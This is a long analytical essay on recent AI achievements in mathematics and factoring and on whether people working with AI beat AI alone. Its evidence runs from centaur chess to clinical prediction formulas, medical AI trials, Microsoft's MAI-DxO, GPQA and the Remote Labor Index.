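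People could have done this without AI agents. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the team that factored RSA-250, told Hall that RSA-260 should take only about three times as much computing and was "certainly feasible". The method and the software already existed, but few people had a reason to spend months of skilled programming on a contest that no longer paid prizes. The agents greatly reduced the effort that programming required. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records, calls the new ones "faster engineering, not a math break".

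The same website estimates that RSA-2048, a number of the size that protects most present-day traffic, is about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896 with the standard method. Factoring it that way would take a trillion GPU-years, or a thousand years on a billion GPUs. An AI that factored it on ordinary computers would show a new capability, because it would have found mathematics that nobody has.

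Aggregated capabilities can still do damage. A 1,024-bit number, the size of many older keys, is only about 30 times harder to factor than RSA-896, according to the formula behind the website's estimate. Someone with 10,000 GPUs could factor a 1,024-bit number in about a month.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The second case is much harder to classify. It concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT, which has *n* variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve three of them, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to determine whether any setting of the variables meets every condition. Trying them all means checking 2^*n* settings, or about 10^30 for 100 variables.

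In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). It holds that there is some constant *c* above zero such that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps. In October 2026 OpenAI's model refuted this with a method whose exponent is roughly *n* multiplied by log log *n*/√(log *n*). That fraction shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the method eventually takes fewer than 2^(*cn*) steps for any *c* above zero.

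According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the company's own refutation on October 16 with no human input, in 14 million output tokens (pieces of words). Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

OpenAI's method does not let anyone solve real puzzles faster. Szeider (2026) calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the method just tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the method will ever beat the solvers people already use. The capability to test is therefore the ability to discover the theorem.

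People with computers had not discovered it in 27 years, but that is little evidence of how hard they tried. Researchers valued the hypothesis because so many other results followed from it, and someone who believes a hypothesis has little reason to spend years trying to refute it. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, published an old draft listing his reasons for believing several similar conjectures. One is that many people had worked on the problems without success, which he called worth noting but not mathematical evidence.

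In Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Gasarch also admits that he overlooked a possibility. The standard measure of how fast computers can multiply two large tables of numbers is an exponent, and lower is better. He recounts that Google DeepMind got it just below 2.37117 in August and OpenAI reached 2.25 in October. Gasarch expected either a further improvement or a long lull, which would have made him suspect that 2.25 was the best possible. He had never considered that someone might prove it was, as OpenAI did in November. Some of AI's lead may therefore come from trying what specialists had dismissed or not thought of, which specialists could also do if someone paid them to.

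Anthropic's list of 92 references suggests that breadth of knowledge was another advantage. Besides work on 3-SAT, it includes papers on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system, and on networks of tensors, which generalise tables of numbers. Few people know all of that literature well, so this may be a real case in which different people knew the facts that had to be combined. However, some of the references date from 2024 and 2026, and Anthropic's model found its method only ten days before OpenAI announced one. Both companies' models may have just become good enough, or the last results needed may have only recently been published, in which case people might have put them together within a few years.

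### What the simpler proofs imply

Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler versions of the proof. A month later, Cook (2026) reported an even simpler one in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. These simpler proofs might seem to show that the problem had been within human reach all along.

The simpler versions show that one person can hold the whole argument in mind, so the number of parts in the proof isn't what kept people from finding it. But O'Donnell and Kintali already knew that the hypothesis was false and had one complete route to the refutation, which removed most of the search. Factoring has the same asymmetry, since anyone can check Weis's two primes by multiplying them.

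Simplification is also common after purely human discoveries. Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) gives the example of the PCP theorem, a central result about checking proofs by reading only a few places in them. Fortnow gave up on fully understanding the original proof, and Irit Dinur later found a much better one. Her proof doesn't show that the original discovery was easy. Fortnow adds that readers can now ask an AI to get them past a difficult step, so a quick simplification in 2026 may come from a human working with a tool.

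Humans with tools therefore either could have found the refutation, but too late, or could not have found it at all. Knowing how many able people had seriously looked for one would help decide which, but probably no one has counted.

### A case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture

Effort is easier to judge when experts believe a statement and want to prove it. Google DeepMind's result of December 2, 2026 is an example. Ordinary whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but in larger number systems there can be more than one. If √−5 counts as a number, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). The class group measures how far a system is from having unique factorization. In 1984 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted its statistics for a large family of these systems, the imaginary quadratic fields. For every odd prime *p*, they expected the class group to have, on average, exactly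 2 elements whose *p*-th power is 1.

Mathematicians proved the case of the prime 3 in 1971. For the prime 5, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), they could not show that the average had any upper limit. The best result, from 2000, limited the total to about *X*^(5/4) for systems up to size *X*, but the conjecture requires the total to grow only in proportion to *X*. For systems up to a trillion in size, that result allows an average of around 1,000. Nobody improved on it for 26 years, until DeepMind's agents, running on an internal version of its Gemini 4 model, proved that the average is exactly 2.

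This is better evidence of a new capability than the 3-SAT result, because specialists had been looking for what the agents found. It is weaker evidence about AI working alone. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the agents as they made the discovery. On a moving baseline, Pagano counts as a person with very good tools, but on a counterfactual baseline he works without the agents and is stuck on the prime 5, as other number theorists had been.

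The most famous results also give a flattering picture of what AI can do. On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. Fortnow reports that this was under 10% of the problems its AI had been given, so OpenAI must have tried more than 3,700. A list that long will contain some questions that generations of experts worked on and others that a few people looked at once, and solving the neglected ones might take only routine work. Even routine work is hard to replace on this scale, though. If each of the 372 problems would have taken three specialists two years, the set would have taken more than 2,200 years of expert work, and there are no spare experts to do it.

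### From proofs to experiments and cooperation

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, warn against inferring broad ability from excellent results on one type of task. They reject the idea that minds can be ranked on a single scale, and expect AI to combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make. If they are right, Grace's levels need to be adjusted, because a problem that is a 10 for people might be a 6 for an AI, while something people find easy might be a 10 for the AI. A new capability in number theory would then be weak evidence of ability in medicine or diplomacy. Likewise, a foolish mistake doesn't show that an AI lacks ability elsewhere.

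Mathematics also suits AI in a way that other fields don't, because a proof checker such as Lean, which verifies each logical step, can reject a wrong proof without any experiment. Suppose one in 1,000 of an AI's ideas is right. If a computer can check 1,000 ideas a day, the AI makes about one discovery a day. If each idea needs a laboratory test, and the laboratory can do two a week, the same AI may wait nearly ten years for a discovery. If one idea in ten were right, it would wait about five weeks. Success in the laboratory therefore depends heavily on judging which ideas deserve a test, and an AI can do well in mathematics without being especially good at that.

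Grace expects something similar. In one future she sketches, AI brings a brief golden age of science that is "only lightning fast in areas where thinking was the main bottleneck", and medicine is her example of a slower area. She adds that some tasks have little headroom, meaning room for anyone to do better. Machines might improve the design of forks twice as fast as people do, but they can't make forks twice as good, because forks are already nearly as good as they can be. AI can't have an important new capability at a task where people are already that close to the limit.

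Cooperation is even harder to replace with reasoning. A vaccine trial needs volunteers, hospitals and a regulator's consent, and an AI that designs a better trial still has to wait for all of them. An established drug company may have a large advantage over the AI in getting this cooperation, because doctors and regulators already know the company and have procedures for working with it. Even the factoring record needed some cooperation, since somebody had to let Weis use the GPUs.

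## Whether a person adds anything to a capable machine

Measuring how much Carlo Pagano added to DeepMind's agents would require giving the agents the same problem without him. Researchers have made such comparisons on smaller tasks for decades. They look for augmentation, where a person with the machine does better than the person alone, and synergy, where the two together do better than either alone. A moving baseline that lets people use the machine is higher than the machine's own score only if there is synergy.

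### From Advanced Chess to a world final full of draws

Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, while he was world chess champion. A year later he played Veselin Topalov in the first "Advanced Chess" match, in León, Spain, where each player had a PC running a chess program. They drew 3–3, although Kasparov had won 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov wrote in The New York Review of Books in 2010 that his advantage in calculating tactics had disappeared once both players could check their moves by machine. His explanation is plausible, though six games are a small sample.

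In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament open to any team of people and computers. Grandmasters with computers dominated the strongest computers playing alone. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. But two American amateurs running three computers at once won the tournament. Kasparov concluded that their skill in directing the programs had mattered more than both the grandmasters' understanding of chess and the other teams' computing power.

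In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Ken Regan examined eight freestyle events from 2005 to 2008, using a stronger program from 2013 to judge the moves. He compared 850 performances by freestyle teams with almost as many by computers alone in the same years. When he ranked them by how often they chose the move the 2013 program rated best, the teams took 85 of the top 100 places. When he ranked them by the average size of their mistakes, the teams did slightly worse than the computers, mainly because of one set of computer matches that allowed more thinking time than the freestyle games. People evidently added something in those years, though perhaps not much.

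The economist Tyler Cowen recalls in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) that the human partner usually decided which program to follow when two of them disagreed, so what the person added often wasn't chess judgement. He writes that the engines have for years been too strong for this to help. Where the choice between programs still matters, a program now makes it. One research team combined up to ten chess systems trained for different strategies, so that when one got stuck another could take over, and the combination played better than DeepMind's AlphaZero alone.

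avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, passes on Gwern's more general prediction that no useful partnership of human and machine will last more than ten years before the human becomes a liability. A reader objected that chess offers limited options and hides nothing from the players, unlike most human work. Gwern replied that in that case Cowen and Kasparov should not have written books that generalised from it. Both have a point. Chess shows how a partnership can end, but a chess player never knows anything about the position that the engine doesn't.

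Correspondence chess is the best place to look for any remaining human contribution, because players have days to think and the rules let them use engines. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, gives examples from his own games in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian champion with a move he had prepared before the game. Engines had missed it because it appears to lose a piece. Engines based on neural networks then closed most such gaps. In the world final, Edwards tried to win by slow manoeuvring in a locked position, which he considers the main hope left to humans. He needed 37 moves to force his opponent to advance one pawn a single square. The next step of his plan would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules count as a draw, and the game ended in a draw.

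According to the correspondence chess league CCLA, draws made up 43.8% of the games in the 14th world final, which began in 1994, and 93.4% in the 30th, which began in 2017. The share fell to 87.5% in the final that Edwards won, but one player in that final lost 13 of his 16 games. At most four of the 120 games among the other 16 players had a winner, and Edwards says that one of his wins came from a clerical error. By August 2026, 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished, and Tani (2026), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, records that all of them were draws.

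A draw doesn't show whether the person or the engine found the moves. But if people still added much to their engines, some would add more than others and would win games. Alternatively, there may be so little room left to improve at chess that even a real human contribution no longer changes the result. In either case, an opponent would gain little by beating a person with an engine instead of the engine alone.

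### Clinicians, formulas and the broken leg

Long before machines were impressive, psychologists had found that people rarely made better predictions than a simple formula. In 1954 Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions about people, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend after parole. In one, a clinician reads the file, perhaps interviews the prisoner, and forms an opinion. In the other, a formula adds up points for facts such as age and previous convictions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reviewed 136 studies and found that the formula almost always did as well as the clinician or better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) put the formula's average advantage in accuracy at about 10%. The formula was substantially better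 in 33% to 47% of that paper's studies, depending on the analysis, and the clinician in only 6% to 16%.

These studies mostly compared people with formulas. Meehl himself gave the best reason to expect the two to do better together. Suppose a formula predicts, from a professor's habits, that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Somebody who knows he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. No formula can include every such rare event, so a person who watches for them ought to improve on the formula's predictions.

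People see too many exceptions to statistical rules. In a 1984 study, Leli and Filskov asked clinicians to recognise progressive brain disease from the results of intelligence tests. A statistical rule was right in 83% of the cases, inexperienced clinicians in 63% and experienced ones in 58%. When the clinicians also saw the rule's answer, the inexperienced group improved to 68% and the experienced group to 75%, but both would have done better by copying the rule. This pattern of augmentation without synergy has kept recurring with far more capable machines.

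### Expert systems at work

The best-known test of an expert system also compared the program with people. In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues gave ten cases of meningitis to MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists at Stanford and several less experienced prescribers. Eight outside specialists then judged the treatments without knowing that some came from a program. They rated 65% of MYCIN's treatments acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five Stanford specialists. This was a remarkable result for a 1970s program. But MYCIN was designed to advise doctors, and the test didn't measure how well they would have done with its advice. Doctors never used MYCIN in routine care.

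Users of the expert system that made the most money instead divided the work with it. Digital Equipment Corporation sold computers as sets of parts that had to fit together, and its staff often got the orders wrong. In 1980 the company started using R1, later called XCON, to complete and lay out each order, while people kept the program's rules up to date as the products changed. By 1986 XCON had processed about 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95% to 98%, and the company was saving an estimated $25 million a year, though nobody ran a controlled trial.

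In medicine, computer systems mostly gave doctors advice or reminders and left the whole decision to them. Garg and colleagues reviewed 100 trials of such systems in 2005. Doctors' performance improved in 62 of the 97 trials that measured it, while patients' health improved in only 7 of 52. Trials run by a system's own developers reported improvement far more often (74%) than other trials (28%). The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a large trial of generative AI in ordinary primary care. Clinicians made better decisions with the tool, but their patients' short-term outcomes did not change significantly.

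Sometimes people did no better with a program than without one. From the late 1990s, American hospitals bought programs that mark suspicious spots on mammograms. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared 271 radiologists' readings with and without these programs, for about 324,000 women. The radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations either way. They caught 85.3% of cancers with the program and 87.3% without it.

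False alarms are a likely reason. Suppose a program puts two marks on each of 1,000 mammograms, and five of the women have cancer. The radiologist sees 400 marks for every cancer and soon learns to dismiss them, including the few that point to a cancer.

### What the meta-analyses found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Across 370 effect sizes from these experiments, the combinations scored an average of 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI scored above about 74% of people without it. But the combinations scored an average of 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

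When people chose between fixed options, the combination of person and AI did worse than the better partner alone, with an effect size of 0.27. When they created something, such as a text or a picture, the combination did better, with an effect size of 0.19. That gain rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, because a person can supply the idea and the AI can fill in the routine parts. In a decision, both usually do the whole task, and then the person picks an answer.

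It mattered even more who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, combining them gained 0.46, and when the AI was better, it lost 0.54. One set of experiments shows both effects with the same interface and the same pool of participants:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

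The people who knew birds could apparently tell which of the AI's answers were wrong. People judging the reviews did barely better than chance, so they had little basis for disagreeing with the AI.

Those experiments mostly predate capable language models. In October 2026 the same three researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026). The update covers only generative AI, uses AI agents to find and read the studies, and includes 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Augmentation is 0.53 and synergy is −0.35, so the combination still does worse than whichever of the person or the AI does better alone. Removing the outlying experiments reduces the loss to 0.20 but doesn't reverse it. Smaller experiments report larger augmentation, perhaps because disappointing small studies went unpublished, so 0.53 may be too high. Only 54 experiments measured the AI alone,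 compared with 451 that measured augmentation, so most of this research hasn't tested whether adding a person improves on the AI's own performance.

The negative figure is odd because someone who can see the machine's answer can always copy it, and so should never do worse than the machine. A loss means that people are changing answers they should have left alone. In principle, they could match the machine by interfering less. Doing better than the machine is harder, and becomes more difficult as the machine improves.

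### How selective a person has to be

Suppose a machine is right in a share *a* of cases. A person who reviews its answers wrongly overturns a share *o* of the right ones and corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones. Together they are right in

*a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

of cases. This is higher than *a* only if *c*/*o* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*).

If a machine is right 60% of the time, a reviewer must be at least 1.5 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overturn a right one to avoid lowering its accuracy. That ratio rises to 9 when the machine is right 90% of the time, and to 99 at 99%. A doctor who corrects half of a machine's mistakes and overturns one in ten of its correct answers would raise the 60% machine's accuracy to 74% but lower the 90% machine's to 86%.

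The formula fits the results for both the birds and the hotel reviews, and it explains why a partnership can fail without the person getting any worse. It also shows that the partnership would work if the person had knowledge that made them very selective about overruling the machine. For example, the colleague who saw the professor's broken leg overrules the machine's prediction once a year and is right every time.

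### Trials that also tested the AI alone

Medicine has produced the most careful three-way comparisons of people, machines, and people using machines. In 2024 Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians up to six written cases and let half of them use GPT-4 along with their usual reference sources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4, only slightly higher than the 74% without it. GPT-4 alone, however, scored 16 percentage points above the doctors who didn't have it. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* notes that the comparison with GPT-4 alone was exploratory, and that the trial's results are consistent with anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8 for doctors using the model.

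The same group then tested treatment decisions, which often have no single right answer. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 physicians worked through five cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), the physicians with GPT-4 did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone in this trial either.

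Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, suspected that the 2024 trial's result was due to the way doctors had used the model. They kept that trial's cases and scoring but changed the procedure. The doctor and the model each analysed the case, and the model then listed where they agreed and disagreed and critiqued each diagnosis. The 70 clinicians who took part scored 75% with ordinary resources, 82% when they answered before seeing the model's opinion, and 85% when the model went first. The model alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different, statistically, from the score of either assisted group.

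This is good evidence that procedure matters, because the model alone had done about as well in the earlier trial, where doctors gained almost nothing from using it. The new procedure closed most of the gap between the doctors and the model but did not put the doctors ahead. A trial of this size could have missed a difference of several points in either direction.

Doctors who use a machine much stronger than they are can still do far worse than the machine does alone. In *RareLens*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested their own system for rare diseases with 23 physicians and 1,287 cases. Physicians scored 0.8% without RareLens and 10.0% with it, less than half the 21.3% that RareLens scored alone.

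RareLens also does a job that might have been left to a person. It combines the diagnoses of many language models, which often disagree, using a learned weight for each. At a patient's first visit, it named the right disease in 15.3% of the cases that at least ten of the individual models had got wrong. Freestyle chess players used to contribute by choosing between programs in this way.

The results are less clear in a broader review of medical trials, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which found only ten eligible studies up to June 2025. In two that measured diagnosis and treatment together, doctors with a model scored about 5 points higher than doctors without one, but Wang and colleagues would expect the effect in a new setting to fall anywhere from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. In studies that also tested the AI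 alone, doctors with a model did not consistently do better than the AI.

Outside medicine, the results have sometimes favoured people. Brodeur and colleagues (2025) divided 288 researchers into 103 teams and asked them to reproduce published social science results and look for errors. Some teams worked without AI, some used it as an assistant, and some gave a chatbot only minimal guidance. The teams without AI reproduced results 57 percentage points more often than the teams that left the work to the chatbot, and about as often as the teams with an assistant. But the unassisted teams found 0.7 more major errors per team than the assisted ones. The pattern in the meta-analysis suggests that the combination should have beaten people alone, since the people were so much better than the AI, but it didn't. The chatbots date from 2024, before agents could work through a long analysis by themselves,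 so the AI-led teams would probably do far better today. People working with an assistant might then score below the AI alone, as Goh's physicians did.

### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

People sometimes reject a machine's good advice or accept its bad advice, and reducing one mistake tends to increase the other. After seeing the AI's advice, junior specialists in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) corrected a wrong initial diagnosis in only 35% to 47% of cases. The same doctors occasionally gave up a correct diagnosis for an incorrect suggestion.

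*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses hospital records to study radiologists who worked with a program that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the program flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. Some still rejected half of its findings while others accepted nearly all of them, and such different responses to the same program can't all be the best one.

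It is harder to say whether the radiologists or the program was right. Some patients had another scan within 30 days of a radiologist diagnosing a clot that the program had not flagged. In 54% of those later scans, radiologist and program agreed that there was no clot. The first diagnosis may have been a false alarm, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. The fall in rejections may mean that the radiologists had learned when to trust the program, or that they had stopped checking, especially as the number of scans each of them read per month nearly doubled. Patient mortality didn't change.

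The doctor can also influence the model. When the doctor answered first in Everett and colleagues' trial, the model's supposedly independent opinion included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when the model answered first. A second opinion is valuable because it can be wrong about different things. If a doctor and a model each miss the diagnosis in 20% of cases, and their misses are unrelated, they both miss it in only 4%. If the model repeats what the doctor typed, they could both miss it in as many as 20%.

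### Whether training or a better division of work helps

Training people to use AI has a mixed record. In a 2023 experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem designed to mislead GPT-4. About 84% of the consultants without AI got it right, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received a short introduction to using it. The introduction had apparently made them more willing to believe GPT-4.

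Longer training may help doctors benefit more from AI. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave doctors in Pakistan 20 hours of instruction in using AI before testing them on written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4o scored 71%, compared with 43% for those without it. The gain was much larger than Goh and colleagues found, although these doctors also started from a lower level. GPT-4o alone still scored about 11 points higher than the trained doctors who used it.

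Explanations can help people judge an answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who saw only a model's answer did 5 points better on radiology cases than physicians without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The gain was 2.5 points when the model listed possible diagnoses and about 12 points when it explained its reasoning step by step. But an explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. AI Consilium cites a study in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with the diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors.

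Dividing the work between people and AI looks more promising, because then nobody has to review every answer. In AutoAnalysis, experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of a task showed more synergy than the rest. Vaccaro and colleagues think this needs further study, because those experiments may have differed in other ways and the researchers tested many such factors at once. The earlier meta-analysis found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance. Their average synergy was positive, at 0.22, but the estimate was far too uncertain to rely on.

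Mammography has since provided a large practical test. In Sweden's MASAI trial, with about 106,000 women, a program first estimated the risk in each mammogram. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, whereas normally two radiologists read every mammogram. Hernström and colleagues (2025) report that this approach found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system, and cut the radiologists' reading by 44%. The program was also far better than those of the 1990s, so the division of work can't explain all of the improvement. Because no group relied on the program alone, the trial shows augmentation but can't establish synergy.

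A division of work between people and a machine lasts only while people are better at some part of it. In chess, that part was choosing between engines, until a program could do it equally well. The parts most likely to last are those that depend on information the machine doesn't have. The medical trials largely leave these out, because their cases are written up after somebody has questioned and examined the patient and decided which findings to record. GPT-4's solo scores therefore depend on that human work. Giving the model direct access to records and test results would make it less dependent on a doctor, but a patient may still mention only in conversation that she has stopped taking her tablets.

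The scoring can also fail to capture what people contribute. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) reports that nine primary care physicians followed established guidelines more closely after reviewing an AI's recommendations, with very few changes for the worse. They didn't adopt every recommendation. Physicians have limited time and budgets, so they put off some tests to a later visit and skip those that are unlikely to reveal much. A language model doesn't work under these limits and can list every test in the textbook, and a score that penalises omissions more than unnecessary tests will favour such a list. The study cites earlier work in which clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective than those of a conversational AI. A model could also learn to account for these limits, given the clinic's budget and how long the patient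 is willing to wait.

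## How AI compares with people who may use their tools

The doctors in Goh and colleagues' trial could use their usual reference sources whether or not they had GPT-4. Other comparisons between people and AI don't let people use such sources. Researchers can have good reasons for this, such as stopping people from looking up the answers, but the results are then weak evidence of how far an AI is ahead of people who have their usual sources at work.

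### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In 2025 Microsoft announced that a system called MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as doctors on very difficult cases. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the test behind that figure. The researchers turned 304 cases that the New England Journal of Medicine had published since 2017 into exercises. A doctor or an AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and gives a final diagnosis. A language model with the full case file provides only the information that the doctor or AI requests. If they order a test that the patient's real doctors never ran, the model makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would suggest that the test was irrelevant. Another model grades the diagnosis, and software calculates the cost at $300 per visit plus the price of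 each test.

MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to poor-value tests and one checks the others' work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model treated antibiotics as the suspected cause, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel's questions to the patient included one about hand sanitiser, and it reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

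With o3 simulating the panel, one version of MAI-DxO was right in 79.9% of cases at about $2,400 each, and the most accurate version reached 85.5% at $7,184. The 21 doctors averaged 19.9% at $2,963, and the best reached 41%. They had a median of 12 years' experience and could order as many tests as they liked, but they could not use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. Nori and colleagues banned these because the real cases are online, and a search might have turned up the answer. The ban also meant that the doctors had to rely on memory, while the AI could draw on what it had learned from a huge amount of text.

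The choice of doctors mattered too. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, and in practice they would have referred many of these patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or with a hospital-like team of generalists and specialists. The test also included no patients who were healthy or had something minor. A family doctor who suspects common illnesses first is usually right to do so, but would have scored badly here. The panel contributed less to the lead than the headline result suggests, because o3 scored 78.6% without it, and the panel mainly cut the bill from $7,850.

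A fairer test followed in October 2026, when *Science* published a new version of the study. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the difficult cases. Doctors scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and online references. News reports used different baselines. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) called the system more than twice as accurate as general physicians, based on the score of doctors who had references. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report, led with a figure of 3.7 times, based on the score of doctors who had none.

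So the ban on references explained only part of the AI's lead. The critics' other point still stands. Сизов (2026) notes in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that specialists or teams usually handle such cases, and neither took part.

A rough calculation shows how much a team might change the result. Suppose five doctors with references are each right in 36% of cases, and their successes are unrelated. At least one of them would be right in 1 − 0.64⁵, or about 89%, of cases, which is more than MAI-DxO managed. A real team of five generalists would do worse, because a case that baffles one doctor tends to baffle the others, and the team has to recognise the right answer when someone proposes it. But a specialist should do much better than 36% within their own field. The experiment doesn't show whether a good hospital would have done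 better than MAI-DxO.

The lead was smaller on more ordinary patients. In the same study, MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 80% of a set of emergency department cases, compared with 47% for doctors. A separate study used real records from Beth Israel, a hospital in Boston. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that an AI model outperformed two experienced physicians using only the records and limited information available to doctors at the time. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) gives the scores as 67% for the model and 55% for physicians.

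All these tests are in writing, which *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* calls the AI's "home turf". The paper compares saying that AI has surpassed doctors to saying that calculators have replaced mathematicians. That analogy is too harsh on Microsoft's test, because MAI-DxO had to decide what to ask next, which is a large part of a doctor's skill. But a doctor who sees a patient in person also notices how ill the patient looks, and the written test leaves that out. Microsoft plans a study at the same Boston hospital in which patients will use MAI-DxO directly while doctors assess those patients independently.

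### Scientists with a search engine

Some tests have let people use tools from the start. *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, meant to be hard to answer with a search engine. To check this, the researchers tested people who had, or were studying for, a doctorate in a different field. These non-experts could use any website but no language model, and they spent more than half an hour per question on average. They got 34% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Experts in the right field got 65%, and GPT-4 got 39%.

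The result shows how little a tool can add when its user lacks the background to judge what it finds. A chemist given a problem in quantum mechanics can find the relevant textbook in seconds but can't learn the subject from it in half an hour. More time might have raised the baseline scores, and access to colleagues certainly would have, because a chemist who could call a physicist would have scored about as well as the physicist.

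Developers usually report scores on "Diamond", a subset of 198 questions. Rein and colleagues chose these partly because most of the non-experts had got them wrong, which largely explains the non-experts' very low score on the subset. In 2024 OpenAI recruited its own experts with doctorates, who scored about 70% on Diamond, while its o1 model scored 77%. By the end of 2025 the leading models scored above 90%, and the test is now mostly of historical interest.

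### Freelancers' paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on paid projects, which can take days rather than the minutes needed for an exam question. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as architecture, video production and data analysis. The average project had taken the freelancer about 29 hours. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent succeeds if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

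In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six of them. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, or nearly 100 projects. In the same announcement, it reported about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

These figures are more impressive than exam scores because the freelancers had their professional software, their own files and as much time as the job needed. A second freelancer, just as good as the first, would score below 100% on the same projects, because some of their work would be worse than the original and would count as a failure. Without ties, they would win half the time. Judges do allow ties, so they would probably score well above 50%. An agent at 41.3% may therefore be closer to an ordinary freelancer than it looks.

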